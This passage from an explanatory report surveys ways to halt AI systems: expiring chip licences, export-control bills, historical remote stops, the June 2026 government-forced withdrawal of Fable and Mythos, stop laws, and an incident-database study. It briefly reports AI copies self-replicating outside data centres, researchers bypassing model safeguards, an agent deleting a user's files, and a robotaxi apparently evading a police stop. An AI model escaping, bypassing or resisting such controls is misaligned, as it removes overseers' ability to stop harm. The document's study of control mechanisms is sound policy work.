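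Licensed chips would close part of this gap, because a copy can't run without a processor. But a copy on a chip without security blocks would never need a licence, and it may not need a data centre. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's October 2026 research, titled "AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating without Access to a Datacenter". A home computer is unlikely to have Petrie's blocks, which are meant for high-end AI chips.

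Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties each agent to a legally responsible person or organisation, and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. An unknown copy would have no access by default, so nobody would need to find it and cancel its permission. A bank could enforce this on its own systems, but a copy could still use any website that doesn't check the register.

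They also argue that no responsible director could deploy an agent that might take irreversible actions without a way to limit and revoke its authority. They add that existing tools can show that an agent has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Expiring permission doesn't show who is responsible either, although an agent whose owner has disappeared would at least stop receiving renewals.

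### Stolen keys and sudden stops

Whoever steals the key that signs chip licences can issue as many as they like. Destroying every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in different places, storing keys in specialised secure hardware, and requiring several independent parties to sign together.

Requiring more signatures on a licence makes theft harder but makes it easier to disable the chips. If any three of five parties can sign, a thief needs three keys, and an attacker who wants to disable the chips has to destroy three. If all five must sign, a thief needs every key, but the loss of a single key is enough to disable the chips.

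Petrie would also use different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key would unlock only one batch. The matching public keys are wired into the blocks' circuits, which prevents anyone from substituting a false key later but also prevents the authority from replacing a stolen one. Unless the designers had included a spare, the affected chips could run on the thief's licences for as long as they work.

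A failure at the authority could cause a mass outage. If licences last 24 hours and chips renew them every 12 hours at staggered times, the first chips would stop 12 hours into the failure and the last after 24. Longer licences leave more time for repairs, but a chip loses whatever remains of its licence when it restarts. A data centre that lost its power and its network in the same storm therefore couldn't resume work until it received new licences, even if it had obtained a week's worth the day before.

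Stopping abruptly can also be dangerous. A data centre training a model can usually resume later from saved progress, but a car can't pull over if the chip that steers it has stopped working, and an agent might stop halfway through moving a company's files. The remedy is an earlier deadline, set for when permission runs low. The car then finds a place to park, and the agent finishes or reverses what it is doing, using a reserve set aside for that purpose. The reserve adds to the run-on, and the earlier deadline works only if the software obeys it. If the software doesn't, a hard stop halts the system when permission reaches zero.

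Chips already in use are a bigger obstacle, since nobody can add new circuits to them. Petrie expects designing and manufacturing new chips to take years, and replacing old ones to take longer. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips is doubling every ten months. At that rate, if every new chip had the blocks and no old ones were retired, the old chips would provide half of the total after ten months and a sixteenth after 40. But the old chips would still do as much computing as before, and a project that wanted to avoid licences would look for them.

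Petrie's earlier work proposed a version in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, using security hardware that chips already have. This version would be quicker to introduce, but a skilled attacker might defeat it by breaching a single point.

Chip licences alone would not stop AI development, even if they worked. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want the world to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and everything else needed to halt dangerous AI development on demand. One of their open research questions is how governments could use controls on specialised chips to keep such a halt in place.

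### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia, which designs many of the chips in question, rejects the idea. After a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied to such suspicions in an August 2025 blog post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have any.

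The post argues that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure, which would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' trust. The post also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case "they decide you shouldn't be driving".

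Petrie's design answers some of this. The blocks wouldn't have to be secret, and there is no hidden "off" command for a hacker to discover and send. With thousands of blocks on each chip, breaking one would achieve little. The signing key wouldn't let anyone read a customer's data, whereas the Clipper Chip's keys would have. Petrie recognises that the chips would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, and that operators of isolated data centres might worry about what other data could leave the same way.

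But this moves the single point of failure from the chip to the authority that signs the licences, where a theft, a fault or a political decision could affect every chip at once. Sharing the keys among several parties reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. If anything, the parking-brake comparison is too favourable to expiring permission, because under Petrie's scheme the dealer can stop the car by doing nothing, rather than having to use a remote control.

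Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. Its objection is more about who controls the switch than whether one should exist. It accepts that users may want to disable their own equipment, and says that optional software they control, such as a remote wipe for a lost phone, is not a backdoor. It also sells a similar control for agents, the Open Agent Safety Platform. According to Blycha and colleagues, the platform launched in September 2026, confines each agent to an isolated space, and can use separate hardware to quarantine one that tries to leave.

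### What Congress is considering

US lawmakers have been moving towards tracking chips rather than halting them. According to Reuters, Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill in 2025 that would have directed regulators to make rules for both tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House that May, takes the opposite approach to halting chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) linked the bill's new urgency to an indictment a week earlier, which charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to China. By then the bill included a clause to ensure that the required security measures would not affect how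 chips function, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

Its sponsor offered a more explicit version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify whether exported AI chips had gone to prohibited destinations. It states that nothing in it directs the department to require measures that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It wouldn't apply to chips in the United States, or to those not designed or marketed for AI data centres.

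Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, argues that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and so already meets Nvidia's demand. That overstates the June wording, which says only that the bill doesn't tell the department to require one. The same passage doesn't change the department's other enforcement powers over exports. Still, the text contains no mandate for chips that stop working without a licence.

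The law would instead allow inventories, on-site audits or location checks. In one kind of location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip look more distant. Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this kind of check with Nvidia's H100 chips.

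The industry has sent mixed messages about whether such tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. On November 30 Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

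By July, the bill was expected to be added to the Senate's version of the defence package with two others on chip exports, according to Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled his support for the measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval needed to attach them, and negotiators expected to release the full package within days. Congress had not yet passed the package, and the bill's final wording could differ from the June text.

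Under that text, a chip that stopped responding would keep running. The department could require someone to report a failed check, after allowing reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Officials would then have to find the chip.

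## Who should hold the switch, and what could they do with it?

Nvidia objects to kill switches mainly because someone other than the owner would control them. People have also argued about electricity meters, nuclear missiles and city buses, disagreeing over whether a remote stop would prevent more harm than it could cause if the wrong people controlled it.

### A switch is also a target

In 2010, when Britain was planning to replace the gas and electricity meters in about 26 million homes, Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria of Cambridge University published a paper called *Who Controls the Off Switch?* Energy companies wanted meters that they could turn off remotely, mainly to move customers who didn't pay onto prepayment. Anderson and Fuloria pointed out that an attacker who sent the same command to every electricity meter would black out the country without having to damage a well-guarded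 power station.

Nobody appears to have carried out such an attack in the 16 years since. That is only mildly reassuring, because the paper was about a rare catastrophe, and 16 years without one is weak evidence of how likely one is.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Austin, Texas, that same year. A car dealership had fitted the vehicles it sold with devices that could disable them if buyers fell behind on their payments. A former employee got past authentication by using a colleague's valid login, and more than 100 drivers found that their cars wouldn't start or that their horns wouldn't stop.

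Anderson and Fuloria suggested limiting how many homes anyone could cut off in a given period. Suppose the meters' control system could not disconnect more than 10,000 homes a day. An intruder with every password would need about seven years to reach all 26 million, while a company chasing unpaid bills would hardly notice the limit. But a similar limit on robotaxis would block an official who needed to stop every one in a city within minutes, because a genuine order of that kind looks exactly like an attack.

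The argument over missiles is older. Nobody can turn back a ballistic missile after launch, so one fired by accident could start a nuclear war. *Aborting unauthorized launches of nuclear-armed ballistic missiles through postlaunch destruction* (Frankel, 1990) proposed controls that would let a country destroy its own missiles in flight. American missiles on test flights usually carried explosives already, so that they could be destroyed if they flew off course. But Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, refused to put them on operational missiles. According to the writer Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, it feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to detonate them all in midair.

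Frankel maintained that a country could secure the system against its enemies. Even if he was right, generals would have had trouble confirming it, because tests can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that an enemy has found none. A false stop would also do more harm in a war, when it could disarm the country, than in a test, when it would waste one missile. The United States could therefore reasonably fit the device to a test missile and leave it off an identical one on duty.

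Some vehicles can be stopped remotely even though nobody asked for that ability. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested two electric buses, one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. It tested them underground, where outside signals couldn't reach them. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and that this gave it access to the controls for the battery and power supply. Yutong couldn't drive the bus remotely, but in theory it could stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter reported no sign that Yutong had ever done so. The VDL bus couldn't receive software updates over the air.

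Anyone who can remotely replace a machine's software can probably stop the machine, so most robotaxis have a remote off-switch, even if their makers don't call it one. Disconnecting a bus from the network would remove the manufacturer's power to stop it but would also block safety updates. Ruter kept its buses and said it would set stricter security requirements for new ones.

### When nobody nearby can stop the machine

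The case for a remote stop is strongest when no one can reach the controls, as at Otłoczyn in 1980. In 2009 police in Visalia, California, were chasing a stolen Chevrolet Tahoe when OnStar, General Motors' in-car service, cut the engine's power remotely and ended the chase.

Manufacturers have also used remote stops against armies. CNN reported that in 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine. The thieves moved some of them more than 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, then found that someone had locked them remotely, though the parts were still worth selling.

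A larger cut-off came in early February 2026. Russian forces in Ukraine had been using Starlink satellite terminals obtained unofficially, and had put some on attack drones. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to restrict service in the country to terminals on an approved list. Russian military bloggers soon complained of outages along the front. Their complaints are better evidence that the cut-off worked than Ukrainian announcements are, because the bloggers had no reason to exaggerate its success. Some Ukrainian units that hadn't registered their terminals in time also lost their connections.

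SpaceX cut off the Russian terminals by having its network stop serving any terminal that wasn't on the list. It didn't need to get a stop order through to them, so jamming could not have kept them connected. This works only for machines that depend on the service, so it would not have stopped a drone steered through an optical fibre.

SpaceX's control over Starlink had worried Ukraine before. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had ordered staff to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in autumn 2022, and that this had left troops without communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters was right, Musk had cut off Ukrainian troops using the same power that Ukraine's government used against Russian troops in 2026.

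### Goodall's limits on lockdowns

Goodall proposes several safeguards for governments that could easily stop a city's cars. One is to use the least restrictive measure that will work, covering the smallest area, the shortest time and the fewest kinds of transport. Another is to ask people to comply, as Boston officials did in 2013, before forcing them to.

Another safeguard is to leave some decisions to elected leaders. Police commanders routinely make tactical decisions, but Goodall regards closing a city as a political one. He quotes Herman Leonard, a Harvard professor, who told Congress that he approved of how Boston's commanders had referred the question to elected leaders. Referring a decision upwards takes time, however, and California has chosen speed by letting firefighters and dispatchers send geofencing directives themselves.

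Goodall would also allow exceptions for medical emergencies, essential workers, people caring for relatives and people with special needs, but doesn't explain how to verify them. An officer at a roadblock can see that a woman is in labour and wave her car through. Without an officer, someone has to tell an automated car that the journey qualifies. If the company checks every claim, the woman has to wait for a free member of staff, but if it accepts claims unchecked, anyone who wants to travel can claim an exception.

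Finally, emergency powers should expire on a set date unless someone explicitly renews them, and officials should review them regularly and publish the conditions for lifting them. An expiry date works well for orders that everybody has forgotten but less well against a government that keeps renewing them, so Goodall also wants independent checks on abuse. He offers the list as a starting point, and no government has yet had to apply it to a fleet of cars without steering wheels.

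### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The US government forced a halt of comparable size in June 2026, affecting two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got around some of the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A company source said the government phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic didn't do so, and at 5:21 p.m. a written directive arrived that barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users'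 nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would cut off all its customers to comply.

That evening Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. Fable replied just before 9:58 p.m. and was unavailable at 9:59. So 4 hours and 38 minutes after receiving the directive, Anthropic had withdrawn a product that, by its own count, hundreds of millions of people used. Its executives were still talking to officials for some of that time, so the shutdown itself may have been much quicker.

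Getting the models back took nearly 19 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some American organisations regained Mythos after government approval on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to expand the government's early access to powerful new models. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

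The two sides disagreed about whether the halt was necessary. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only minor flaws. In the company's later tests, every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. The government has published neither the directive nor specific evidence for it.

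The law behind the order is uncertain too. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that the Commerce Department probably sent an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein finds this use plausible but doubts that running a model on an American server from abroad counts as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

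The directive was poor by the standards Goodall proposes for lockdowns. It deprived Americans of a product they were still allowed to use. It made no exception for foreign employees who might have helped fix the problem. It had no publicly known expiry date or conditions for lifting it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also objected that the government had reviewed the model before its release and then disabled it within 24 hours of a company's complaint. If a complaint can halt a model that quickly, competitors may be tempted to file weak ones.

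Several critics still think governments need this power. Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, ridicules the evidence but argues that the White House must be able to have a model taken offline for a good reason. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* is warier and asks whether Washington now has a kill switch for American AI companies that it can use whenever someone finds a vulnerability.

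### Copies that no company can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable because every request went to servers where the company could refuse it. Customers never received the model's weights, the billions of numbers it consists of. Their programs sent questions over the internet and got back answers or, after 9:59 p.m., an error message. Jamming would not have kept Fable available, because a customer cut off from the servers was also cut off from the model.

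An agent using Fable might still have continued its task if its program could switch models, since the error message recommended an older model, Opus 4.8.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without contacting the developer, who may not know the copy exists. A government could make a website remove the files, but this would prevent only new downloads from that site. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced the demonstration, and the Chinese company that makes it has released the weights of its Kimi models. If those tests were sound, the ability that worried the government was still available after Fable no longer was, in a model that no American order could recall.

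A government can't easily confirm that a model has been deleted, even when it knows exactly who has it. Perez describes the US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 order against Everalbum, which had trained face-recognition software on customers' photographs without proper consent. The commission told the company to delete the resulting models, then had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had done so. An off-switch for downloaded weights would have to work by some means other than deletion, such as through the chips that run them or the services an agent tries to use.

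### Stop buttons in law

Perez found no American law specific to AI that gives any official the power to halt a running system, which may be why the government resorted to export controls. Laws elsewhere mention stopping systems but often don't specify who should do it.

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to let a human overseer interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. The supplier must build in this ability, and the organisation using the system must suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. No public authority can press the button, and the Act doesn't define a safe state. Regulators can order some products off the market. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can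 fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

South Korea has nearly the opposite gap. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might order a company to activate one that was never built. A newer AI law, in force since January 2026, supports research into how to build shutdown functions.

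In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, with one co-sponsor. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. After what the bill defines as a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take such steps. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get an answer within five days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting. It went to a House subcommittee and had not become law by early October.

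An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and every modified version under their control. This duty would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded and controlled. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, a risk that few stop laws mention. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

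These gaps are typical. Perez compared forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system while it is running. The other four suspend a service or withdraw permission to use it. None of the forty fully explains how several parties should coordinate a stop, what records they must keep or when the system may restart. The comparison excludes traffic law, including California's robotaxi rules.

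### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified the same 1,400 incidents. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had set in advance and decided the hardest cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

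In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. The other 241 ended as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical stop inside the system | 32 | 13% |

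The built-in stop, which is what most people mean by a kill switch, was the rarest of the five. In 340 of the 972 incidents in which no stop was used, one was available and someone could have used it. Perez illustrates this with an escalator near Boston, where a man fell in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

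In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle but didn't exist. Perez judged that 506 of these lacked a legal power or duty to use technology that was already available, and that 126 lacked the technology. But among systems that act with little supervision, such as robotaxis and AI agents, 30 of 35 cases lacked the technology. A law that gave officials the power to stop an AI agent might therefore achieve little unless it also required someone to build the technology for doing so.

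The 80% figure includes a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the car drove under a lorry that its cameras had failed to distinguish from the sky. No remote operator could have reacted in time. Perez also doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. As he acknowledges, the database contains only publicly reported incidents, which are unlikely to include stops that prevented all harm, so the true share of dangerous AI failures that someone stops could be much higher than 20%.

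The finding about missing legal powers is weaker still. The two models' classifications matched in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had matched, and changed the classification of five. He also made it a rule to classify harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although no technology can reliably screen out such content beforehand. Classifying those cases as technical gaps would change the balance between legal and technical gaps.

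Only two incidents involved a system that appeared to resist a stop. In one, from 2022, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a San Francisco police officer who had pulled it over. Cruise said the car was moving to a safer place to stop, so this may not have been resistance.

### Several places to stop

Perez concludes that no single kill switch can control an AI agent, because its model, program, tools and computers usually belong to different companies. He would require whoever controls each part to maintain a working off-switch and use it when ordered. Before anyone put the agent to work, every company involved would also have to agree on a plan for stopping it.

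Having more places to stop an agent helps most when any one of them is enough. Suppose three companies each act in time 90% of the time, independently. The chance of ending the harm is 99.9% if any one of them can do it alone, but about 73% if all three have to act. An agent that has already sent instructions to several services is closer to the case where all must act, which is why Perez emphasises planning so much. Voluntary cooperation has been fragile. One participant in the group of companies and organisations that fought the Conficker computer worm from 2008 recalled that the group could not compel any member to act, because that member would have left.

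Perez would also give a public agency emergency power over the companies that supply computing and connect agents to their tools. The agency's orders would have to name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, affect other users as little as possible, expire after a short time and state the conditions for restarting. Companies could get a prompt review. These limits are close to those Goodall suggests for cars. Judging by what outsiders have seen of it, the June 2026 directive met few of them.

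The sceptics' objection applies to each new switch, however, because an impostor could try to use any of the six. Perez accepts this, and wants the checks on who is giving an order to run outside the agent's control. Expiry and prompt review would limit the damage from an official's bad order, but a forged order could cut off a hospital's software before it expires. Perez would therefore require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI.

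He also assumes that some stops will fail. Equipment that an agent controls should have a manual stop that anyone present can use without a password. For some actions, the law could require a delay before the result becomes permanent. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before completing it, or an email service would keep deleted messages recoverable. Summer Yue would still have had to run to her computer, but she could have restored whatever the agent deleted before she got there.
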